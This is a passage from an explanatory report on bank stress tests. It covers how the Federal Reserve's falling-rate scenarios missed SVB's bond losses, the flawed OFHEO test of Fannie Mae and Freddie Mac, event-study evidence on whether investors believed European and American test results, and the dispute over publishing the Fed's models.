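| Ten-year Treasury yield | About 1.5% | Falls to 0.75%, then returns to 1.5% | Rises to about 2.5% by early 2025 | About 3.8% |

The baseline scenario, which followed economists' average forecasts, was closer to events than the severe one, but it also fell far short. When the results came out in the summer of 2022, some borrowing costs were already above their peak in the severe scenario. The American Bankers Association (2022), a trade group, gave the example of mortgage rates, which the Federal Reserve had assumed would peak at 3.8%.

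Falling rates were a reasonable assumption for a recession, because central banks usually cut rates when unemployment rises. They also hurt banks somewhat by reducing the interest earned on loans. The problem was that the Federal Reserve made the same assumption in every test. According to its *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*, the three-month rate fell or stayed at 0.1% in all five tests from 2019 to 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the Federal Reserve had also reduced the number of scenarios after the 2018 law. In several earlier years, it had used a milder second scenario in which rates rose.

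In 2022, the Federal Reserve considered rising Treasury yields only in an extra shock for banks with large trading operations. It applied that shock to trading positions and similar holdings, much as CEBS had applied its price falls only to trading books in 2010. Most of the bonds that American banks owned were outside the trading book.

### How higher rates cut the value of a bond

A bond pays a fixed rate of interest, so its price falls when new bonds pay more. Suppose an investor buys a ten-year bond for €100 that pays €1.50 a year, and new ten-year bonds then start to pay 4%. Nobody will now pay €100 for the old one. Its price drops until a buyer would also earn 4% a year on it:

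1.5 × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.04 + 100 ÷ 1.04¹⁰ = 12.2 + 67.6 = €79.7 (after rounding)

The first term is today's value of the ten interest payments, and the second is today's value of the final €100 repayment. The investor has lost about 20% on a bond that carries almost no risk of default. If the bond had only one year left, its price would be 101.5 ÷ 1.04, or €97.6, because the owner would earn the low rate for only one more year. If the yield on new bonds fell to 0.75%, as in the 2022 scenario, the ten-year bond would be worth €107.2. A bank holding such bonds would have gained about 7% on them in the test and lost about 20% in reality.

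If all of Harbour Bank's €20 billion of government bonds are like this one, they are now worth €15.9 billion. The €4.1 billion loss is more than two-thirds of the bank's €6 billion of capital. Yet the bank may still report a capital ratio of 10%, depending on the accounting category it uses for the bonds.

A loss on a bond in the trading book always reduces the bank's capital ratio. For available-for-sale bonds, only the largest American banks must count the loss. SVB had opted out of doing so, which had the same effect as the filter that protected Dexia's ratio. A bank keeps a bond it intends to hold to maturity in its accounts at roughly the purchase price and discloses the market value in a note.

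At the end of 2022, SVB had available-for-sale bonds that had cost $28.6 billion and were worth $26.1 billion. It also had bonds that it intended to hold to maturity, which had cost about $91 billion and were worth about $76 billion. The first two rows below are the Federal Reserve's figures, and the third is simple arithmetic.

| SVB's parent company, end of 2022 | Capital ($bn) | Capital ratio |
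|---|---|---|
| As reported | 13.7 | 12.1% |
| Counting losses on available-for-sale bonds | 11.8 | 10.4% |
| Counting losses on held-to-maturity bonds too | About 0.6 | About 0.5% |

The third row reduces the loss for tax in the same proportion as the second row. That is generous, because a bank can use a tax loss only if it later makes a profit. Without tax relief, the losses on the held-to-maturity bonds alone, about $15 billion, were larger than SVB's capital.

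Critics of the 2018 law often point out that the older rules would have made SVB count its losses on available-for-sale bonds. Even then, its capital ratio would have been 10.4% (second row), more than twice the legal minimum of 4.5%. The Federal Reserve argues that a lower ratio might have led SVB to raise capital or change its business earlier, which is plausible, but a ratio of 10.4% would not have suggested that the bank was close to failure.

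Counting every bond at its market price can also mislead, because a bank's deposits become more valuable when rates rise, as long as customers keep their money in accounts that pay little or no interest. On that view, SVB could have waited for its bonds to mature, and its true position was better than 0.5%. But this benefit disappears if customers withdraw their money.

### The run

The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000. Most of SVB's customers were technology companies and the funds that invest in them. Their balances were far above the limit, so about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured.

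Uninsured depositors have a good reason to leave early. Suppose Harbour Bank's customers withdraw €15.9 billion, and the bank sells all its bonds to pay them in full. It now has €80 billion of loans and owes €78.1 billion to everyone else. If it then has to sell the loans, a discount of 2.4% uses up the remaining capital, and the customers who waited will share any further loss. A depositor who expects others to leave should therefore leave too, even if she thinks the bank would survive if everyone stayed.

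For months, SVB's depositors could have worked out its losses from its published accounts, but few seem to have paid attention. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more on the morning of 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank.

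Signature's customers withdrew about a fifth of its deposits that day. Its dependence on uninsured deposits was a bigger problem than its bonds, so a test with rising rates might have revealed little of its weakness. First Republic was more like SVB, although its losses were mostly on low fixed-rate mortgages to wealthy customers. It lost about $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter and survived until May with deposits from larger banks and emergency loans.

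### What SVB's supervisors knew

The Federal Reserve's (2023) review of SVB's failure, published on 28 April, is harshly critical of both the bank and the Federal Reserve. It shows that SVB's own measurements had revealed warning signs that a stress test with falling rates would have missed.

SVB regularly estimated how far the value of its assets, minus its debts, would fall if interest rates rose by one percentage point. From September 2020 to October 2022, the estimated loss exceeded the bank's own limits most of the time. In April 2022 SVB responded by assuming that its customers would keep their deposits for longer. According to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, this lowered the estimated risk without reducing the actual risk. Between March and July 2022, while rates were rising quickly, SVB also gave up the hedges that protected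 its income against rising rates, because its managers were more worried that rates would soon fall.

SVB treated its liquidity the same way. In August 2022 its internal test showed it was about $18 billion short of the cash it would need in a 30-day crisis. In October it changed two assumptions, which reduced its estimated need by about $13 billion.

The Federal Reserve's supervisors saw much of this. They had rated SVB's handling of market risk "Satisfactory" since 2018. Usually one examiner reviewed it in two or three weeks, sometimes while covering other subjects. The supervisors postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 to examine management and liquidity first. In November 2022 they told SVB that its interest-rate simulations were unreliable. They planned to lower the rating, but the bank failed before they sent the downgrade letter. On 14 February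 2023, less than four weeks before the failure, Federal Reserve staff briefed the Board on the effects of rising rates and specifically mentioned SVB.

According to the review, the delay happened because supervisors spend most of their time on areas with poor ratings, so years of satisfactory ratings made a closer look at SVB's interest-rate risk seem less urgent. They also examined liquidity lightly because they had rated it "Strong." The ratings were confidential, so they could not mislead depositors, but they did mislead the supervisors. A public pass on a stress test can also mislead the officials who gave it if they then look less closely at the bank.

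### The 2023 test

The Federal Reserve published its 2023 scenarios on 9 February, a month before SVB failed. Short-term rates had risen so much that it could now assume a very large fall, from 4.0% to 0.1%. In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2023), which covers 23 banks, unrealised bond losses reduce the largest banks' capital by $98 billion at the start of the test, but falling rates cut that to $61 billion by the end of the hypothetical recession. The combined capital ratio fell by 2.5 percentage points, less than in 2022, and the Federal Reserve attributed the smaller fall mostly to the path of interest rates.

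The results for Charles Schwab suggest how SVB might have done. Schwab is best known as a stockbroker, but it also holds its customers' spare cash and invests much of it in bonds. Its share price fell by about a third in March 2023 because investors feared that it had the same problem as SVB. In the test, its capital ratio started at 21.9%, had a projected low of 22.8% and ended at 27.0%. It had few loans that could go bad, so it made money throughout the simulated severe recession. Schwab survived, so the result was not wrong, but it did not address what had frightened investors.

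In the same exercise, the Federal Reserve tried out an exploratory shock with higher inflation and rising interest rates, but did not use the results to set capital requirements. The bank regulation blog bankregblog traces the idea to earlier suggestions by Barr and by Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, so the shock was not a response to SVB. It applied only to the eight largest and most interconnected American banks, and only to their trading positions and their dealings with other financial firms. Their losses came to about 1.1% of risk-weighted assets, compared with 1.3% under the ordinary market shock. Only Wells Fargo lost more under the exploratory shock.

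The exercise was still useful, because the losses came from different sources and many of the banks had a different largest counterparty. But it would not have exposed SVB's weaknesses, even if SVB had been large enough to take part, because it did not cover bonds outside the trading book or test whether depositors would leave.

In June 2023 the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2023* reported that large banks were "well positioned to weather a severe recession". That may well have been true, but the three banks that failed that spring did so without a recession.

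### Whether a capital test was the wrong tool

One response to the failures is that nobody should expect a capital test to predict a run. SVB ran out of cash, as Dexia had, and supervisors have other tools for that risk. The best known is the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the money that might leave in a 30-day crisis. Banks subject to the full requirement must keep the ratio at 100% or higher.

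SVB was exempt from this requirement in March 2023. Federal Reserve staff calculated that in every month of the previous year, the bank would have met the reduced version for mid-sized banks but failed the full version. In February 2023, its ratio under the full version would have been 82.6%, a shortfall of about $14 billion. So the full requirement would have given a warning that the capital test did not. But customers withdrew nearly three times that shortfall in one day, so an extra $14 billion would not have saved the bank.

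In testimony to the Senate, Paul Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, argued instead that anyone could see from SVB's regulatory filings that it was probably insolvent at market prices and in danger of a run (Kupiec 2023). He said supervisors needed neither a capital test nor a liquidity test, and that the 2018 law had nothing to do with the failure. The third row of the SVB table supports his first point, since it takes only a subtraction to calculate. He is also largely right that the Federal Reserve's own stress test would not have helped, given its scenarios. He goes too far if he means the law made no difference at all, because the old rules would have required SVB to test itself against dangers specific to its business.

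Capital still mattered, because depositors ran after they learned about losses. A capital test that counted all bonds at market prices and assumed a sharp rise in rates would have shown by 2022 that SVB was weak, but not when or how fast its depositors would leave. In his letter introducing the review, Barr wrote that the Federal Reserve should strengthen banks broadly instead of focusing on specific risks, and he listed multiple stress scenarios among the steps already in progress.

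### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Adding scenarios does not help if the model behind them is out of date. By 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-chartered companies, owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them and required it to run a stress test. Unlike the Federal Reserve's later tests, this one included both a large rise and a large fall in interest rates, as the law required.

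OFHEO needed almost a decade to build the test, which took effect in 2002. Experts praised it as state of the art. In a paper that Fannie Mae published that year, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company that met the standard was "effectively zero". Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that it was in force. In September 2008 the government took control of them because they were insolvent, and the rescue eventually cost $187.5 billion.

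*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructed the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which were about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its default model on loans from 1979 to 1997 and never updated it. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times what the model predicted. One reason was that borrowers with small down payments had become much riskier. In the older data, people who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's price were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%, but by the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely.

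The researchers then re-ran the test with better models but kept OFHEO's scenario. They compared the estimated losses with the legal minimum capital for mortgage guarantees, which was 0.45% of the loans.

| Default model | Quarter in which estimated losses passed 0.45% | Estimated losses when the government took over |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| The same model, updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
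| Updated, with extra data such as local unemployment and house prices | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

OFHEO's scenario was also mild. It assumed that house prices would rise slightly for ten quarters and then fall by a total of 11%, but they fell by 18%. With the real path of prices and the best model, the test would have given a warning in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue. OFHEO could not have known that path in advance, and Frame and colleagues accept that a test is not flawed merely because reality turned out worse than the scenario. But OFHEO could have updated its model with data that already existed.

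Even the improved test suggested that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which the researchers do not believe. The test gave this result because OFHEO counted only the loans that the companies already had. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not include them. In this respect OFHEO's rule was less realistic than the static balance sheet in the EBA's tests, where banks replace the loans that mature.

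OFHEO had reasons for leaving the model unchanged. The law required a test that outsiders could replicate, so OFHEO published every equation, and any significant change required another public consultation. Publication also let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac work out in advance which loans the test treated lightly. The two companies were powerful opponents that spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. Frame and colleagues suggest that OFHEO's staff were reluctant to propose changes that might hurt the companies. The dispute since 2025 over changing the Federal Reserve's test is also partly about how much of a test to publish. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, but OFHEO's experience shows that it can also make them harder to correct.

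## Whether investors believed the tests, and for how long

The European passes of 2010 and 2011 were mistaken, but a mistaken pass creates false assurance only if people believe it. Critics often claim that the easy passes misled investors and that the authorities then lost credibility for years. Credibility here means how much outsiders change their beliefs when a tester announces a result. Share prices are a partial check on both claims, because investors who change their minds about a bank tend to trade its shares within hours.

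Professional investors seem to have taken some comfort from the results of Europe's 2010 stress tests and very little from those of 2011. European supervisors regained some credibility later, once they began to report large capital shortfalls and had money ready to fill them.

### How an event study works

An event study measures how a share price moved around an announcement, after taking out the part that general market movements explain. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, first used a calm year, from July 2006 to June 2007, to estimate how each American bank's shares usually moved with an index of financial companies. They could then calculate

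abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × index return)

where α is the share's average daily drift and β is how strongly it follows the index. They added up the abnormal returns over three days, usually the day before an announcement, the day itself and the day after.

Suppose Harbour Bank's shares usually move 1.2% when the index moves 1%, and stay flat on average when the index is flat. Over the three days around its test result, the index falls 5%, so its shares should fall 6%. They fall only 2%, which makes the abnormal return +4%. Harbour's shareholders lost money that week, but the announcement counts as good news because they would probably have lost more without it.

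An abnormal return measures surprise, so a return near zero after a supervisor passes every bank is ambiguous. Investors may have been certain that every bank would pass, in which case the result didn't fool them, or they may have ignored the test.

### How prices reacted in 2010 and 2011

CEBS published its results on the evening of Friday 23 July 2010. On the following Monday, shares in the tested banks had an average abnormal return of 4.7%, and by the end of that week it was 5.3%. We would expect this if investors found the results reassuring, at least compared with what they had feared.

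The relief was limited. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* compares bank shares and the price of credit default swaps on government debt in roughly the six months before and after each test. These swaps are contracts that pay out if the government defaults. Their price is the yearly cost of insuring the debt, so it rises when investors think default is more likely.

| Test | Bank shares, before | Bank shares, after | Cost of insuring government debt, before (percentage points) | Cost of insuring government debt, after (percentage points) |
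|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2009 | −13.7% | +19.1% | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| EU, July 2010 | −0.3% | +2.3% | +0.43 | +0.52 |
| EU, July 2011 | −19.5% | −21.7% | +1.04 | +0.67 |
| Ireland, 2011 (measured from September) | −67.2% | +78.9% | +2.04 | −1.93 |
| Spain, September 2012 | −1.8% | −5.6% | −0.44 | −0.90 |

European bank shares hardly moved in the six months after the 2010 results, even though Ireland needed a rescue during that time. But the cost of insuring western European government debt against default kept rising. Investors were worried about governments, but CEBS had assumed that none would default.

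Two event studies seem to disagree about the 2011 test. *Supervisors as Information Producers* (Petrella and Resti, 2013) found that prices reacted to the results, which investors had not been able to predict. The EBA had published about 3,400 figures for each of the 90 banks, which the paper called an unprecedented effort at transparency. *What Matters Most in the Design of Stress Tests?* (Candelon and Sy, 2014) compared all the American and EU-wide tests from 2009 to 2013 and found that publishing the results usually raised the tested banks' share prices. The 2011 test was the only EU-wide one with a significant negative reaction.

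The two findings are compatible because investors can dislike a test and still learn from it. A bank that passed with a large margin also had to publish its holdings of Italian bonds, which investors could judge for themselves. Petrella and Resti tried to separate the two kinds of information. Prices responded to the detailed figures on banks' existing business and to measures of how badly each bank did in the adverse scenario. These measures included rough indicators of liquidity risk, even though the EBA had not tested banks' ability to find cash. Government debt holdings seemed to matter on their own but not once other variables were included.

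Bianchi's *The Reasons Why the 2011 Stress Tests Did Work*, a summary written for Resti's university, puts the sample at 96 banks and stresses the striking difference in returns between banks that had passed and banks the EBA had not tested. The size of the reaction is less clear, since *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance*, a later study of American and European tests, describes the effect Petrella and Resti found as minor.

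Investors as a group were probably not misled in July 2011, since they read the EBA's data and sold. Some may have been misled in 2010, when prices rose on news that turned out to be wrong about Ireland. But that gain of about 5% was small compared with what shareholders in the Irish banks later lost.

### What share prices implied about capital

Instead of waiting for a reaction, researchers can use market prices to run a rival test. Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2014), in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, compared the official results with a measure that needs only public data. The measure estimates how much capital a bank would lack if the whole stock market crashed, by 40% over six months in the usual version:

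shortfall = k × (debt + E) − E

E is the market value of the bank's shares after the crash, estimated from how they moved in past market falls. k is the required capital ratio, which is 8% for American banks and usually 5.5% for European ones because of differences in accounting.

Harbour Bank has €6 billion of capital in its accounts and owes €94 billion. Suppose that investors distrust its loans and value all its shares at €3 billion, and that a crash would halve that to €1.5 billion. The bank would then need equity worth 5.5% of €95.5 billion (its debt plus the €1.5 billion), or about €5.25 billion, so it would be short by about €3.75 billion. The same bank passed the official test with a capital ratio of 7%.

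Unlike an official test, the market-based measure uses market values and compares capital with total assets, so bonds with a risk weight of zero count in full. Acharya and colleagues found little relation between the official and market-based rankings of banks when official shortfalls were measured against risk-weighted assets. The two rankings agreed more when the required capital depended on total assets. The banks that looked strongest by the official ratio did no better than the others when the debt crisis worsened in 2011.

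Dexia fits this pattern. It started the 2011 test with €17 billion of capital. That was 12.1% of its risk-weighted assets, one of the better ratios, but only 3.1% of its €548 billion in total assets.

This suggests investors had already discounted the passes, since anyone could calculate the market-based shortfall on the day of the results. But market prices aren't a reliable alternative to supervision. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* shows that the index of Irish financial shares peaked in February 2007 and had lost 97.7% by the end of 2010. In early 2007, when Irish banks were making their worst loans, a measure based on their share prices would have been reassuring. Investors recognized that the European tests were lenient only after the crisis had made them suspicious.

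### Who else may have relied on a pass

Small investors had less reason than professionals to check the EBA's spreadsheets. Bankia, a lender formed from seven Spanish savings banks, passed the 2011 test on 15 July, and its shares began trading five days later. It had planned to sell them for between €4.41 and €5.05 each but cut the price to €3.75 because professional investors showed little interest. About 350,000 small investors bought shares, many through the bank's own branches. The state rescued Bankia in May 2012, and these shareholders lost most of their money.

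Bankia is the nearest thing to a natural comparison between people who discounted a stress test pass and people who may have believed it. But it doesn't prove that small investors relied on the test, because they had also seen an advertising campaign and official support for the share sale. Spain's Supreme Court sided with small investors in 2016 because of errors in the prospectus.

Dexia also had shareholders who were unlikely to have studied its bond holdings. They included ARCO, a cooperative group with about 800,000 members, most of them ordinary savers, and a fund owned by Belgian municipalities. Both went into liquidation after Dexia's collapse. They had invested years earlier, so the 2011 pass cannot have persuaded them to buy, but it may have made them less inclined to sell. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, which would be hard to detect in share prices because savers who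 simply hold their shares make no trades.

Fully insured depositors had little at stake in the tests, but governments had much more, because a pass gave them a reason to postpone an expensive rescue.

### The American test of 2009

The 2009 American test is the usual example of a test that people believed. Supervisors examined the 19 largest American bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. On 7 May 2009 they announced that ten of the 19 needed more capital, $75 billion in total. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion, Wells Fargo $13.7 billion and the car-loan company GMAC $11.5 billion. Banks had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury promised to provide it if private investors would not. Public money or powers held ready to deal with whatever fails a test are called a backstop.

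Peristiani and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied share prices around four announcements. Prices barely responded to the announcement of the test on 10 February, which had few details, or to the publication of the method in April. The table shows how prices responded to the other two events for the 18 companies with traded shares. Each cell gives the result with all banks weighted equally, followed in brackets by the result with larger banks weighted more.

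| Average abnormal return | 23–25 February: terms of the backstop, no plan to nationalise | 6–8 May: results |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that turned out to need capital | +24.6% (+16.8%) | +12.8% (+10.1%) |
| Banks that did not | +1.9% (−0.1%) | +3.1% (−2.2%) |

Shares in the weak banks jumped in February, more than two months before anyone outside government knew the results, so investors had worked out for themselves which banks were weak. Morgan admits in a plain-language summary, *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (2011), that the researchers were surprised when those shares rose again in May, since the news was that the banks lacked capital.

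One explanation is that investors had expected worse. Forecasts of the total shortfall had ranged from $100 billion to $200 billion. To check this, the researchers needed to know how large a shortfall investors had expected at each bank. They used the February jump as a stand-in, because a promise not to nationalise weak banks helps only a bank that investors think is weak. They then estimated

May return = a + b × shortfall + c × February return

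Among banks with the same February return, a shortfall larger by 1% of assets went with a May return about 1.1 percentage points lower. Without the February return in the equation, the shortfall did not explain May returns. The conclusion is that investors had anticipated which banks lacked capital, but not how much each lacked. This evidence rests on 18 banks and an indirect measure of expectations.

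The test's scenario was mild, so its severity can't explain why investors believed the results. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* calculates that the assumed fall in output was one standard deviation (a measure of how unusual it was by past experience) worse than the baseline, compared with about 1.3 in the 2010 European test and 1.5 in 2011. Critics complained in May 2009 that the "adverse" scenario was close to what forecasters already expected. The scenario assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% that year, but the actual average was 9.3%.

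Supervisors found fault with ten banks, more than half of those tested, so a pass was informative. The banks acted on the findings. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, report that these ten and several others raised $100 billion of common equity afterwards. Only GMAC needed the Treasury's backstop.

But investors were probably trusting the government as well as the tests. In February 2009 a senator asked Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chair, whether some banks were too big to fail, and he replied "Absolutely." Soon afterwards, shares in the next 50 largest banks, all untested, began to drop while shares in the 19 tested banks held steady. Investors may have concluded that the government would protect those 19 and perhaps no others. The economic outlook was also improving, and Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary,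 gave this as one reason the shortfalls were smaller than people had feared.

### Ireland and Spain after their rescues

Ireland retested its banks in March 2011 under the terms of its international loan. Investors no longer had to rely only on the central bank's judgement of the loans, because it hired BlackRock Solutions, an American firm, to estimate the losses and published a comparison of those estimates with its own. The central bank required a Core Tier 1 ratio of 10.5% in the baseline scenario and 6%, plus a buffer, in the adverse one. It also tested liquidity. Four banks with about 80% of the system's assets took part. They needed €24 billion in capital, including €13.3 billion for AIB, which had passed the CEBS test eight months earlier.

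Investors took time to respond. The figures for Ireland in the table of tests start in September 2011, when the International Monetary Fund confirmed that the banks were carrying out the plan. Over the next six months, Irish financial shares rose by almost 80% from a very low level, and the yearly cost of insuring €100 of Irish government debt fell by €1.93. This starting date makes the test look more successful, because the researchers picked the point at which confidence returned. In July 2011 European leaders had also cut the interest rate on Ireland's rescue loans, which would have helped by itself. The same month, a group of North American investors agreed to buy about a third of Bank of Ireland for €1.1 billion. This may be better evidence than any index, because they put their own money into a bank whose losses outsiders had just estimated.

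In June 2012, two consulting firms published a first estimate of how much capital Spanish banks needed. Spain had no detailed plan for a backstop to provide that capital, so investors weren't reassured until July, when it signed an agreement for European loans to its banks. One of the firms followed with a detailed test in September, based on an outside audit of the banks' loans. Over the next six months, the cost of insuring Spanish government debt fell further, but bank shares fell by 5.6%.

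### The EBA's capital exercise and the ECB's 2014 review

After Dexia's collapse, the EBA reassessed large European banks in its capital exercise of late 2011, this time without a hypothetical scenario. It valued their government bonds, including those outside the trading book, at September market prices and told the banks to reach a Core Tier 1 ratio of 9% by June 2012. In December it calculated that they needed about €115 billion in additional capital, compared with the €2.5 billion shortfall found in the July test.

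Confidence in European governments improved after the results, but later that month the ECB began making large three-year loans to banks. In the summer of 2012 it also promised to buy the bonds of governments in trouble if necessary. Falling insurance costs therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the EBA. The ECB's money probably mattered more, because the immediate danger to the banks was that they couldn't borrow.

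In 2014 the ECB was about to become the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks and didn't want to inherit hidden losses, so it began with an asset quality review, in which supervisors and outside auditors checked whether banks had valued their loans correctly. It then ran a stress test with a pass mark of 5.5% in the adverse scenario. The review covered 130 banks and cut the reported value of their assets by €48 billion. Twenty-five banks fell short by a combined €25 billion, but 12 of them had already raised enough during the year to cover their shortfalls.

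The price evidence on whether investors learned anything from the ECB's results is mixed. Most banks' share prices and the cost of insuring their debt hardly changed, and the clearest reactions were at weak banks. Shares in the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena, which had the largest shortfall, lost more than a fifth of their value on the next trading day. Investors in the other banks may have expected the results, since the ECB had spent a year explaining its method and banks had raised capital in advance, or they may not have cared about them.

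The Irish bank Permanent TSB also failed the ECB's test, with a shortfall of about €855 million. Its predecessor was one of the four banks tested in March 2011, so even an externally reviewed test with plenty of money behind it hadn't permanently fixed the bank's capital problems. The ECB's scenario assumed low inflation but no falling prices, and euro area consumer prices were lower in December 2014 than a year earlier. The drop was small and did banks little harm, but a scenario with deflation would have been reasonable at the time.

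### Results without a pass mark

In 2016 the EBA stopped using a pass mark. It published the results of 51 banks and left supervisors to decide how each result should affect that bank's capital requirement. One advantage is that a bank at 5.6% no longer gets the same label as a bank at 12%.

The 2016 test had no pass mark, but people could still judge banks by an earlier one. Banco Popular in Spain finished the adverse scenario with a ratio of about 7%, above the 5.5% that the ECB had required in 2014. In June 2017 its customers withdrew so much money that the ECB declared it failing, and Santander bought it for €1. The test had again left out the risk of a run. It was more accurate about Monte dei Paschi, whose ratio fell below zero in the test and which needed state money in 2017.

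According to *On the informative value of the EU-wide stress tests* (Georgoutsos and Moratis, 2019), investors learned more from the 2018 test than from the 2016 test. Even in 2018, the effect was limited to banks based outside the euro area or in countries with heavy government debt.

The European Court of Auditors examined the 2018 test in *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019). It praised the amount of data the EBA published, but found that the EBA had chosen banks by size instead of risk, leaving out some vulnerable ones, and that the shocks were milder than those of the 2008 crisis. The EBA also had little control over how well national supervisors and the ECB checked the banks' figures. Readers couldn't tell how many banks would have broken their own capital requirements, which was arguably what they most wanted to know.

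The authorities had a reasonable answer to the criticism of severity, because the 2018 scenario left the EU economy 8.3% smaller than in the baseline, a bigger gap than in any earlier EU-wide test. That gap looks less severe when the baseline is strong, as it was in 2018, because the economy falls from a higher level. The criticism of bank selection is harder to answer, because CEBS had missed Anglo Irish Bank eight years earlier by choosing banks by size.

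European supervisors had repaired much of the damage to the tests' credibility by 2019, but the auditors' report makes it hard to say that credibility had fully returned. The ECB (2022) concludes from share prices that stress tests help to restore confidence, especially in uncertain times, though it has an interest in this conclusion because it helps to run the tests.

### Whether American investors kept listening

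Candelon and Sy found that the effect of the American tests on share prices shrank after 2009. This could mean that later tests contained less news. Flannery and colleagues argue that an average return is the wrong measure. If one bank's shares rise by 4% and another's fall by 4%, the average is zero, even though investors changed their minds about both banks. They instead averaged the size of the moves, regardless of whether shares rose or fell.

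One study covered nine dates from 2009 to 2015 on which the Federal Reserve published results. The average abnormal share-price move was 2.75% for tested banks and 2.38% for large banks that were not in the tests. Tested banks' share prices moved more than in the preceding months on all nine dates, and the difference was statistically significant on seven. Trading volume also rose. The reactions were stronger at riskier banks and at those with more debt relative to capital. Hirtle, Kovner and Zeller reach a similar conclusion in *Liberty Street Economics*, the New York Fed's blog, where they write that the tests continue to provide new information.

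The cost of insuring the tested banks' debt against default moved unusually only in 2009. Shareholders also reacted to later results, perhaps partly because the Federal Reserve could by then block a bank's dividends. Lenders care mostly about whether a bank will survive, and they seem to have learned little about that from the tests after 2009. Flannery and colleagues suggest that lenders thought the adverse scenarios were very unlikely. They also note that the period was fairly calm and few banks failed, so investors might react differently in a crisis.

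### What prices cannot show

Event studies can show that a test gave investors new information, but not whether that information was correct. If every investor had believed CEBS about AIB and bought its shares, an event study would have recorded a large positive reaction, and the researchers would have called the test informative. The 4.7% rise in July 2010 is consistent with either a useful test or a misleading one. Telling which it was requires knowing what happened to the banks later, so the case records are more useful here than event studies.

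Prices also reflect both a bank's health and the chance of a rescue. If creditors expect the government to pay, the cost of insuring a weak bank's debt may stay low even if nobody believes the test. Over longer periods, other events also move prices. American bank shares fell by 20.5% in the six months after the Federal Reserve's 2011 exercise, but mainly because the European crisis got worse that summer, so few people would treat the fall as investors' judgment of the exercise.

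*Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* avoids some of these problems by measuring how much credit-rating agencies disagree about the same bank. If a test makes banks easier to understand, the agencies should disagree less, and they did after the American stress test results between 2009 and 2019. Agencies can still agree on a wrong rating, as they did for many mortgage bonds before 2008.

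Share prices provide no evidence about banks without traded shares, including Anglo Irish Bank after the state nationalised it. They also provide little evidence of whether small savers, local politicians and supervisors believed the tests, and these may be the people most likely to take an official pass at face value.

### The dispute over publishing the Federal Reserve's models

Since the end of 2024, the Federal Reserve and the banks have been arguing about how much of the US stress test should be public. The Federal Reserve publishes its scenarios and a description of its models, but banks can't fully reproduce the results that help set their capital requirements. In December 2024, a day after the Federal Reserve announced that it would consider major changes to the test, bank and business lobby groups sued, arguing that the law requires the Federal Reserve to publish its models and scenarios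 and invite comments before using them.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve Board proposed to publish its stress test models and how it designs scenarios, and to ask for comments on important changes before making them. It also invited comments on the 2026 scenarios. Governor Barr voted against the proposal. He argues that banks would adjust their portfolios to suit the published models and that the models would become harder to change. The Board's freeze on capital requirements, announced in February 2026, gives it time to consider the comments.

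Both sides say they are defending the test's credibility. Banks say nobody should trust a secret model that can raise a bank's requirement by billions of dollars from one year to the next. Money and Banking's 2016 blog post *Transparent stress tests?* answers an earlier version of this argument by predicting that banks under pressure to raise their returns would forecast the scenarios and work backwards to the models. Its main example is the published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

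The fear that banks will game the tests is well founded, but secrecy gives only limited protection. For the banks that took both the 2013 and 2014 tests, projected losses were almost perfectly correlated between the two years, so a bank could predict much of its result from the previous year's. Outside commenters might also have caught the repeated assumption that interest rates fall in a recession, although the scenarios were already public and few people objected before 2022.

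If the Federal Reserve publishes everything about its stress test, event studies will become less useful for judging whether investors believe it. Investors could calculate each bank's result in advance, so prices would not move when it was announced. They would also not move if investors had stopped paying attention.

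## Economic models of why a supervisor sets an easy test

If easy tests lead investors to stop believing a supervisor, it can't calm the next panic. Some supervisors probably set easy tests out of carelessness or under industry pressure, as OFHEO may have done with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But economists have also built models in which a competent supervisor, acting only in the public interest, chooses a test that weak banks are likely to pass. In most of these models, exposing a weak bank does damage, and the choice of test depends on whether the government can afford to contain that damage.

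### The costs and benefits of publishing results

Goldstein and Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, explain why supervisors shouldn't necessarily publish everything. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 that a person making a decision alone never expects to lose by having more information, but his result assumes a world that doesn't react. Bank managers behave differently when they know that results will be public, and depositors don't decide alone, because each has to guess what the others will do.

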